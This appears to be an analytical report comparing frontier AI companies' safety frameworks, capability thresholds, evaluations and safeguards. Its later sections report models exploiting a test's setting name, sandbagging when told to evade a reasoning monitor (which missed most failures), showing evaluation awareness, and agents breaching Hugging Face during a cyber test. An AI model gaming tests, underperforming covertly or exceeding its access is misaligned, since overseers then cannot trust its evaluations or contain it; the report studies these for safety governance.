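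Anthropic's threshold therefore requires a much smaller speedup than OpenAI's, though it comes with conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect a pace of progress that is double both what it would otherwise expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the increase, and the trend must be likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A model also reaches the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what they cost.

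In July 2026, Anthropic decided that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed sharply, because the steady trend might continue. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration. But a company could then depend on AI for most of its progress without reaching the threshold, as long as the models could not replace the whole research staff. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

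Google has two thresholds for AI research and does not specify a speedup multiple for either. A model reaches the lower one if people have used it to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the higher one if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. The lower threshold, like OpenAI's late sign, can only be confirmed after the acceleration has begun.

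### Levels, outcomes and test scores

Until February 2026, Anthropic tied its thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were sets of required protections. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic originally promised to pause if the protections for the next level were not ready in time. Anthropic's May 2025 policy required ASL-3 protections for a model that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a CBRN weapon. ASL-3 covered misuse and theft of the model by non-state groups. Anthropic expected to require ASL-4, which it had not yet fully specified, for a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program.

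Version 3 of the policy kept capability thresholds but removed the lists of protections for future levels, which Anthropic had found too rigid. The company now uses ASLs only to describe protections for existing models. For each threshold, it describes an argument that a developer should be able to make. At the lower weapons threshold, for instance, a developer should argue convincingly that the model, whether used or stolen, will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic presents these arguments as recommendations for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following them on its own. It also acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good assessment. Outsiders can check a list of protections more easily than they can judge whether an argument is strong enough.

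Google identifies the main foreseeable ways in which a model could cause severe harm, then defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimum abilities a model would need to do so if nobody took precautions. It has one such level each for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, so none of these domains has a higher level like OpenAI's Critical. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels for lesser dangers, including CBRN attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

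Meta also replaced its framework in April 2026, and announced the new one in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes and describes scenarios that could lead to them. In one scenario, a model needs much less time or money than expert teams to find and exploit flaws in popular software that would take those teams at least a month on average. Unlike the 2025 version, the new framework also covers loss of control, where the outcomes are that developers can no longer evaluate a model's safety before deployment or monitor its behavior afterward.

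At Meta, a model is High if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to any scenario. It is Critical if merely continuing to develop it could do so. A model is also Critical if deploying it could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk under its release plan. The same model might therefore be Critical if Meta planned to publish its weights but only High if Meta planned to offer it through a monitored service. Taking the release plan into account is reasonable, but a definition that depends on whether mitigation is possible does not fit well with Meta's statement that its thresholds represent the risk before any mitigation.

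xAI was the only one of these companies to set numerical limits on test scores. Under its framework of December 2025, xAI (2025) would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. The model also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

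These limits were precise, but they measured how a model behaved rather than what it could do. A model with expert knowledge of virology would pass the biology test if it refused 96 percent of the restricted questions, and a model that knew very little would fail if it tried to answer them all. The limit was also fairly lenient. If each restricted question had an independent 5 percent chance of being answered, a person who asked 20 would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

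*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the LessWrong forum about an earlier version with the same limits, called the limits "near-meaningless" because meeting them provided little evidence of safety. It also noted that xAI had played down one model's MASK results because the model was intended for coding, although the rule contained no such exception. xAI (2026) dropped both numerical limits in June 2026 and now estimates the probability and severity of each risk and makes an overall judgment. It also added harmful manipulation, which only Google, of these five developers, had previously included in its main framework.

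### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

xAI moved closer to using a risk threshold by considering probability and severity. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold limits the harm expected from it. In the simplest case, expected harm is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity.

An example with invented numbers shows how a risk threshold differs from a capability threshold. Suppose five groups a year try to build a biological weapon. Each has a 0.1 percent chance of success without AI and a 1 percent chance with a certain model, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The model then adds 5 × (0.01 − 0.001) × 10,000 = 450 expected deaths a year. If safeguards block the dangerous help 99 percent of the time, the figure falls to 4.5. The safeguards don't change the model's underlying ability, so they don't affect whether it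 crosses a capability threshold. Under a risk threshold of ten expected deaths a year, however, the developer could release the model only with the safeguards.

The conclusion depends on numbers that nobody knows well. If 50 groups tried each year instead of five, even the protected model would add 45 expected deaths and exceed the limit. The success rates are just as uncertain, because nobody can test them directly. A capability threshold avoids most of these estimates. Testers can study whether a novice does better on a laboratory task without estimating the number of terrorists.

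Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argued in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because they limit risk directly, but are harder to evaluate reliably. A risk threshold might, for example, limit how much a model may increase the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. They recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They also thought that regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable, because regulators have the most legitimacy to do so.

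Since then, companies have combined the two kinds of threshold without clearly following this sequence. Google's weapons threshold requires that a model's help result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is a measure of risk, so to apply this threshold Google's staff need not only test scores but also assumptions about who would attack and how often. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds mostly describe abilities, although OpenAI also estimates probability and severity for regulators.

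None of the five developers sets a maximum acceptable probability of harm for these thresholds. OpenAI states how bad a severe harm is but not what probability of it is acceptable. Without that probability, an outsider cannot tell whether High represents a similar amount of danger in biology and cybersecurity, or whether OpenAI set either threshold at the right level.

### How much harm counts as severe

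| Document | Harm it covers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident |
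| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or fundamental destabilization of global systems |
| Meta, version 2 | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects |

If "thousands" begins at 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's bar is 40 times as high as California's for casualties and 200 times as high for money. The gap therefore matters most for cyberattacks, which often do mainly financial damage. California's definition counts damage to or loss of property, while OpenAI's "economic damage" could also include other costs, such as lost business.

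The definition in California's law, which xAI quotes in its December 2025 framework, counts serious injuries as well as deaths. The example in OpenAI's document for regulators mentions only deaths. An attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the legal definition but not OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's definition could still cover such an attack, because the document says the definition "includes" harms of the size in the example.

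Anthropic deliberately uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense rather than a legal one, but it gives a comparison for new chemical and biological weapons. The February version referred to damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In May 2026, Anthropic lowered the bar to include weapons whose consequences could be comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

Severity mainly determines which risks OpenAI tracks. It has less influence on whether a model is rated High, because the biological threshold refers only to "known biological or chemical threats" and sets no minimum number of people such a threat must be able to kill.

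### Whether the thresholds are too vague

The biological High threshold requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. OpenAI defines "counterfactual" by comparison with the tools of 2021, but does not say how much a novice's chance of success must increase for the assistance to be "meaningful". In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman asked what share of novices a model must enable to create a threat, and could not tell whether the answer was 0.01 percent or 100 percent. If a million people had the necessary background, 0.01 percent would be 100 potential attackers and 100 percent would be a million.

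The examples in OpenAI's document for regulators help only a little. A model in the lowest weapons tier may already give step-by-step instructions with specific parameters and fix common problems without being asked. A model in the next tier, which uses the High wording, gives information similar to what an expert would provide in person and enables "accurate and successful troubleshooting". Careful reviewers could easily disagree about the tier of a model that solves most laboratory problems but misses the unusual ones.

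Other developers use similar language. Anthropic refers to models that "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and Meta to models that "substantially contribute" to a scenario. Thresholds can be more specific. Karnofsky's tripwire specified the attacker's resources and a 10 percent chance of success. In May 2026, Anthropic also made its threshold for new weapons more specific. Previously, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic now describes a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programs. A model reaches the threshold if it can replace the world-leading specialist such a team would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of perhaps a few hundred people.

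A more specific description still leaves room for disagreement. One of Anthropic's earlier thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely, a job that companies actually hire for. When Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, it said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. xAI's limits, by contrast, were easy to check but had little to do with the danger. Some vagueness is therefore acceptable in a threshold that describes the ability that matters. OpenAI should still say roughly what share of novices it has in mind, because even an approximate figure would rule out most of the range that Stein-Perlman described.

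Stein-Perlman was more worried about cybersecurity. He thought the Critical threshold sounded extremely high and the High threshold was "pretty vague". He feared that AI could greatly increase the power of human hackers before it automated their work. OpenAI's wording may allow for this, because it lists automation as one way of removing the bottlenecks to larger attacks. But OpenAI gives no example of another way and does not explain how well defended a "reasonably hardened" target is.

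## How a company decides that a model has crossed a threshold

At OpenAI, staff test a model, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on whether the model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" or meets any of the other thresholds. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful example of this process because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model's biology results test by test.

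### Which models OpenAI assesses

OpenAI applies the Preparedness Framework to any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risk. The framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, including GPT-6 Astra. It also covers any agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that substantially advances the state of the art, even if only OpenAI's employees will use it. An older model needs a new assessment if OpenAI changes the conditions of use so much that the earlier reports no longer apply, for example by publishing the weights or letting customers train the model further. Models that OpenAI derives from a model below the High threshold are ordinarily exempt, unless there is reason to think their abilities have grown significantly. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear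 cases.

Most of this assessment happens shortly before release. OpenAI assesses a model during development only if its forecasts suggest that the model could already pose a severe risk then. The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 exposed a weakness in this timing. According to OpenAI, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, so the testing itself caused the harm.

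OpenAI has since added checks at earlier points. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in a sandbox, practical use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI also reported that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

### Automated tests and deeper studies

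OpenAI runs "scalable evaluations" on every covered model. These automated tests measure abilities that serve as proxies for the dangerous ones. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. OpenAI relies on automated tests because it now releases models too often to run a long study each time. It checks their results with slower "deep dives", which can include experts trying to get dangerous help from the model, laboratory experiments with human participants, or an assessment by an outside organization.

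The tests are supposed to show what a determined attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI therefore promises to test a version that rarely refuses requests on safety grounds, using the most capable settings and the best available software for connecting the model to tools. If OpenAI planned to publish the weights, it would also have to consider what an attacker could achieve by training the model further.

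For the High threshold in biology, OpenAI assumes that a novice's main obstacle is a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially the tacit knowledge that scientists pick up by doing the work and rarely write down. It ran four automated tests of this skill on GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | Task | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Pick out every true statement about a laboratory problem (322 questions, some with images) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
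| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Explain how to fix a serious error in a commonly published procedure (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Choose the answer that only people with hands-on experience or contacts in the field would know (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find and correct a mistake in a procedure that is not available online (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

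OpenAI bases the thresholds on how human experts did on the same tests. For three of the tests, the threshold is roughly the score that only one in five experts exceeded. For the tacit-knowledge test, it is the score for giving the experts' most common answer to each question. Astra exceeded the threshold on three tests and fell short on ProtocolQA, which covers the published procedures that one might expect a language model to know best.

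The framework calls for testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, but on these four tests OpenAI used one that still refused some questions. It counted each refusal as a correct answer to get a cautious upper estimate, which put the tacit-knowledge score above the threshold. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers out of 60, or 54 with the refusals added, against a threshold of 48. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves out refused questions instead. That method would give a score of 38 out of 44, or 86 percent, which is also above the 80 percent threshold.

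OpenAI has separate tests for the Critical level, which concerns models that help an expert design something new. Astra had to predict the results of laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished. In one test, it ranked variants of a virus by how well they would package genetic material. A perfect ranking would score 1, a simple baseline that uses a freely available model scores 0.288, and OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 0.600. Astra scored 0.528, almost the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also fell below the thresholds on the other three tests, two of them by a wide margin (0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, and 0.45 against 0.75).

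OpenAI concluded that Astra was not Critical in biology. It acknowledged that thresholds for three of these tests were difficult to set, and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The experiments were deliberately far removed from any weapon, and one involved viruses that infect only bacteria. The low scores are therefore good evidence that Astra had not mastered biological design, but much weaker evidence about how far it was from the Critical threshold.

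### What a score can prove

As Karnofsky pointed out, a poor score on a question test is more conclusive than a good one. In a made-up example, a company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a new model has the dangerous ability. A model with the ability would pass the test 95 percent of the time, and a model without it would pass 60 percent of the time, because the questions are easier than the real task. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to 11 percent. If it passes, the chance rises only to 61 percent. The same imbalance arises whenever a test is clearly easier than the task it stands for.

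A low score is reassuring only if the testers drew out the model's full ability. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because elicitation methods keep improving. A model that fails a test in March may pass it in June with the same weights. OpenAI says it takes this uncertainty into account and reassesses its tests as techniques improve, but it does not say how far below the threshold a score must be for the company to be confident that the model has not crossed it.

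### From the test results to a decision

The Capabilities Report that staff submit to the Safety Advisory Group includes anything that affects how to interpret the scores. The group then has three options. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend the matching safeguards. If the automated scores stayed below their indicative thresholds, it can find that the model has not crossed one and recommend no further action. Or it can ask for a deep dive to get more evidence.

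The group also weighs how sound the tests were, so it could in principle decide that a model with high scores is below the threshold. This flexibility is sensible when the tests are imperfect, but it makes the outcome depend on who the members are and whom they answer to.

OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a designee, appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which the leadership can renew. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, but these are only recommendations. The leadership makes every final decision about capability levels, safeguards and release, and can accept whatever risk remains. It can also decide without the group's participation, since the framework gives the group no power to "filibuster".

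This arrangement prevents a committee from blocking a decision by delaying it. It also means that nobody at this level is independent of the chief executive, who has commercial reasons to release the model. The board of directors, which sits above the chief executive, can reverse a decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. But the framework does not require the committee to approve a release beforehand, so the board's power depends on the committee learning of a problem and choosing to act. The description that OpenAI published in November 2026 is no firmer, saying only that decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group.

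Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, and can report suspected violations. For major releases, OpenAI also promises to publish its test results and its reasons for deploying the model, though it may redact or summarize them. The public usually sees the group's work only in a system card, after the decision.

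### Precautionary ratings

When tests can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, a company can run a slower, better experiment or treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI both did the latter with the first models they gave stronger protections.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. It had not concluded that the model had reached the weapons threshold, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. In one of its trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those who could also use Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63 percent. This result made it hard to argue that the model was harmless, but it could not establish that the model was dangerous, because a plan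 is much easier to produce than a weapon.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, as its first High model in biology. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the rating as a precaution.

According to OpenAI, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026, although some trade reports name a later model. OpenAI again called the rating precautionary. Its tests for the High level in cybersecurity have included an internal set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model tries to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and CVE-Bench, in which it tries to exploit publicly known flaws.

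A precautionary rating lets a company put safeguards in place before the danger is certain and avoid an argument over tests that nobody fully trusts. Repeating the rating for later models also takes fairly little extra work, because OpenAI expects most later releases to reuse the safeguards it has already built.

But a precautionary rating can also leave the underlying question open for a long time. In September 2026, fourteen months after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI still described its High rating in biology as precautionary and said that further laboratory studies with human participants might change the conclusion. By then, Astra had beaten the experts' mark on three of four tests. A reader who sees only "High" cannot tell whether OpenAI suspects that a model can help a novice or is fairly sure of it.

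Precaution is far more disruptive at the Critical level because it can halt development, but OpenAI applied similar reasoning there. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical abilities in cybersecurity, and it delayed parts of the model's development while it investigated. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, after further tests in which the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in well-protected software.

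### Why OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement

GPT-6 Astra did not reach High in the third Tracked Category, AI self-improvement. In November 2026, OpenAI rated the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, High in this category. It is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released outside the company. The related GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below the threshold. Both GPT-6.2 models are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology.

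OpenAI used the same five tests for both generations. One gives the model 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. GPT-6 Astra solved 32 of them, or 78 percent, which OpenAI said was below its indicative threshold for High. In a second test, the model has to write faster low-level code for OpenAI's own chips. In a third, it has five hours and a single chip to improve an existing language model through further training. A fourth is a set of 72 machine-learning competition problems.

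The remaining test, NanoGPT, measures how much faster the model can make the training of a small language model. The score is the share of the original training time that it saves:

score = (original time − new time) / original time

If training took 100 minutes at first and 40 minutes after the model's changes, the score would be 0.6. The best human solution scores 0.724, so it trains the small model about 3.6 times as fast as the original. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz called GPT-6.2 Astra's result on this test a huge jump. He thought it showed how quickly AI goes from being little help with a task to being very helpful.

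The High threshold describes a model that gives every researcher the equivalent of a very good engineering assistant, and none of the five tests measures this. Whether a model meets the threshold depends on how the researchers use it and how much more they get done than in 2024. A model could do well on short, self-contained problems and still be little help on a project that lasts for months. Mowshowitz did not think the tests gave a full picture, but considered them good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model internally. Outsiders do not have that experience, and it is also hard for them to check the line between the two new models. Mowshowitz noted that the two differed very little on OpenAI's general index of capability, although several other tests separated them clearly.

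The rating also matters for the testing process. OpenAI's analysis of the risk, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes a model that alters evaluation code or results, or misleads researchers about their experiments. A company that uses such a model to build and run tests for the next one needs a way to check that the model has not weakened those tests.

### Where the testing breaks down

As models improve, tests become saturated, meaning that most new models pass them and the results can no longer rule out a capability or distinguish one model from another. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four High-level biology tests for this reason, the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench. Astra passed both. Retiring them would leave Astra with one pass, on the virology test, and one fail, on ProtocolQA. In cybersecurity, OpenAI has already retired the capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench.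 It has also replaced older self-improvement tests, some because models had nearly mastered them and one because it contained problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions.

A test that still looks hard can also give misleading results. Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark of known software flaws, and OpenAI suspects this was partly because it had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then remembered a different one and used that to break in. In a biology test, the model had to judge which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many would. Some intermediate versions of Astra worked out that there was only one because the name of a setting in the test environment included "single_true". OpenAI found this by reading the transcripts and has since retired the test.

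Models that recognize they are being tested are harder to deal with, because they can deliberately do badly on a capability test, which is called sandbagging. Awareness alone does not distort the result, just as students who know they are taking an exam usually try their best. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of being evaluated, even when it did not say so, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness.

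OpenAI tested whether Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught. When told to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. A second AI system monitored Astra's written reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor detected fewer than 11 percent of its deliberate failures, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's in the same test. On a set of programming tasks, it detected none of Astra's deliberate failures. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to underperform covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

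These results show what Astra can do on instruction, and OpenAI did not find that it underperforms without being told to. When the testers told it to do badly and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but did not ask it to hide anything, it did not try to conceal what it was doing. Even so, these results make every reassuring score weaker evidence. In the made-up example above, a failed test was informative because a dangerous model would pass 95 percent of the time. If dangerous models held back often enough to pass only 60 percent of the time, the same as harmless ones, the company would learn nothing from a failed test.

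The biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra show how hard it is to tell whether a model is holding back during tests. OpenAI's tests found very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. SecureBio saw gains on some tests and losses on others, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. Mowshowitz's best explanation is that the model detected that it was being evaluated and held back, consciously or not. A simpler possibility is that the tests measure different skills and the model improved in only some of them. The published results don't establish which explanation is right, but they do show that OpenAI's automated tests alone would have given an incomplete picture.

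Outside testers could help more if they had enough time and access. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning. Astra could follow a rule about what its reasoning may contain in 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute therefore thought that Astra had abilities that could let it evade monitoring, but ran out of time to test whether it could actually do so during long tasks. The institute had also planned to use summaries of the model's reasoning for monitoring, but up to 80 percent of them were missing in its tests on long simulated cyberattacks.

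SecureBio had better access. OpenAI gave it a version of Astra without the usual biological refusals and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous answers, so SecureBio could test the underlying ability much more directly. But the Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any outsider such access. OpenAI promises independent testing only if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper study, and only "when available and feasible". The advisory group may also seek an independent expert's opinion but does not have to.

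### The dispute over the preparedness team

This work requires specialists, and in August 2026 OpenAI and the Financial Times disagreed publicly about what had happened to the company's. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays the newspaper's report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face breach. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Responsibility reportedly passed to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost their job, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining before selling shares to the public.

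OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. The spokesperson added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, published the denial above its original article and admitted it should have asked for comment first. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

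In both accounts, different people lead the work on each kind of risk, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form one team. This could matter when a danger spans several categories, because a group that specializes in one area may not see the whole problem. For example, a model might use its hacking skills to interfere with its own biology tests. In OpenAI's account, Jain is in a position to see across all three areas.

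The Preparedness Framework never mentions a preparedness team, so it does not settle the dispute. It assigns duties to the advisory group, the head of the safety organization, the leadership and the board, and leaves it to the chief executive to provide enough staff and money. OpenAI could therefore have dissolved the team without breaking any rule in the document.

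## What safeguards are required, and when rivals can lower them

OpenAI can release a model rated High only after showing that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company promises to start work on these safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for the formal rating.

The requirements differ by category. A model rated High in biology needs strong security, as well as protection against misuse before outsiders can use it. A model rated High in cybersecurity also needs protection against its own harmful actions before OpenAI's staff use it on a large scale. For a model rated High in AI self-improvement, OpenAI requires only security controls. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman wished that using such a model inside the company would also trigger safeguards against misalignment. GPT-6.2 Astra needs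 those safeguards anyway because of its cybersecurity rating. A model that excelled at AI research but not at hacking might not need them, unless OpenAI also found that it could act on its own for long periods.

### From the rating to a release

OpenAI's staff list the plausible ways a planned release could lead to severe harm. For each one, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and the minimum result it must achieve. For a model rated High in biology, the list might include a novice who disguises a question about a pathogen as coursework, a banned user who returns under a new name, and a thief who copies the weights. Refusals help against the novice and identity checks help against the banned user, but neither helps against the thief.

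The staff put all this into the Safeguards Report, along with an assessment of the residual risk (what remains with the safeguards in place) and any important limitations. If the Safety Advisory Group is not satisfied, it can propose more testing, stronger safeguards or a different kind of release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

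Version 2 changed how OpenAI measures safeguards. Under the 2023 beta, the company planned to rerun its dangerous-capability tests on the protected model and see whether the scores fell. OpenAI now calls that approach flawed. Stein-Perlman explains that safeguards usually work if a tester simply asks the dangerous question, but a determined user will try a jailbreak. OpenAI now aims to test each safeguard separately, including against people trying to defeat it.

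### What OpenAI can argue

OpenAI separates harm by a malicious user from harm by a misaligned model and lists claims it could make about each. The examples in the table come from the framework, and OpenAI does not promise to use all of them.

| Source of harm | Claim | Possible safeguards | Possible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Robustness: users cannot get the dangerous help | Refusal training, filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data | Attacks by experts, public rewards for finding jailbreaks |
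| Malicious user | Usage monitoring: OpenAI stops misuse before the harm grows too large | Automated detection, human review, bans | Share of attacks detected, time taken to respond |
| Malicious user | Trust-based access: the people with access will not use it for severe harm | Identity checks, usage limits, gradual release | Watching for abuse as access widens |
| Misaligned model | Lack of autonomous capability: the model cannot carry out the harm alone | None, since this is a claim about ability | Tests of long-range autonomy |
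| Misaligned model | Value alignment: the model avoids harm even without instructions | Training, tools that detect or correct deception | Tempting the model to do harm, checking the record of past models |
| Misaligned model | Instruction alignment: the model follows its instructions, and these rule out the harm | Training to follow instructions and to recognize uncertainty | Large-scale use in realistic settings |
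| Misaligned model | System oversight: people and other AI systems catch harmful actions | Monitors, human approval of actions, logs that nobody can edit | Testers who play or train a hostile agent |
| Misaligned model | System architecture: the model lacks the access it would need | Sandboxes, limited internet access and credentials | Attacks on the containment |

For every plausible known route to severe harm, OpenAI has to establish "one or more" of these claims, so in principle one good claim is enough. That is reasonable for a model that cannot act alone, because its motives would then matter little, but it is a poor rule when the claims are hard to verify.

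The suitable claim also depends on the kind of harm. Monitoring works well against a hacking campaign, which may take many steps and give OpenAI time to close the account. It works less well when a single answer could give someone the last information they need to poison people, because they would still have that information after being banned. In such cases, OpenAI could rely more on refusals, or restrict the most sensitive help to laboratories it has vetted.

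Stein-Perlman considers the misuse claims sound in principle but has serious doubts about two of the claims for misaligned models, value alignment and instruction alignment. OpenAI would support these two claims largely by observing how models behave in tests and in past use. He objects that a scheming model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occur in testing. Even if a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3 percent, because a model that fails that often has a 5 percent chance of passing them all. At that rate, it would fail about 3,000 times in a million tasks. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which is doubtful for models that recognize when they are being tested.

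Oversight and architecture look more promising because they do not depend on the model being aligned. Testers can train an agent to be as hostile as they like and check whether the monitors catch it. But monitors can also fail, and OpenAI found that one missed most of GPT-6 Astra's deliberate failures. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains wider access.

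### Security controls

Refusals and monitoring work only on the copy of a model that OpenAI runs, so security controls are meant to keep anyone from stealing a copy. Most of the controls OpenAI lists for High models are standard practice at careful technology companies. Staff get only the access their jobs require and log in from company-managed devices with more than one form of identification. Several people must approve critical changes to infrastructure. OpenAI also encrypts data, separates its networks, vets its suppliers, keeps security staff on call around the clock, and has outside auditors check the controls.

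These are sensible measures, but the list does not specify which attackers they should stop. Stein-Perlman thinks nobody can judge a company's security from principles of this kind. He wanted OpenAI to report, for instance, that competent testers had tried a particular attack and failed, and to list the attackers it does not expect to withstand. Anthropic has been more open about such limits. In May 2025 it stated that its ASL-3 security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, because it considered biological misuse more likely to result from a widely shared jailbreak than from theft by an employee. For more dangerous models, it recommends that the industry reach roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND.

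### How much two layers add

OpenAI calls its approach defense in depth, meaning that if one safeguard fails, another may still prevent the harm. The benefit can be large, but it depends on how likely the safeguards are to fail together.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that malicious users make 1,000 serious attempts to get help with a weapon. The model refuses 90 percent of them, so 100 get past the refusals. A monitor that catches 95 percent of attempts then stops 95 of those 100, and 5 succeed:

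0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5 percent

Multiplying the two failure rates is correct only if the failures are independent, but an attempt that gets past the refusals is probably more likely than others to get past the monitor. A pathogen question disguised as vaccine research may get past both, especially if OpenAI trained the model and the monitor on similar examples.

If the 95 percent comes from a test on all kinds of attempts, the monitor would miss 50 of the 1,000. In the worst case, all 50 are among the 100 that the model did not refuse. Then 50 attempts (5 percent) succeed instead of 5, even though neither safeguard's score has changed. To find out which figure is closer to the truth, OpenAI would have to test the monitor on attempts that got past the refusals.

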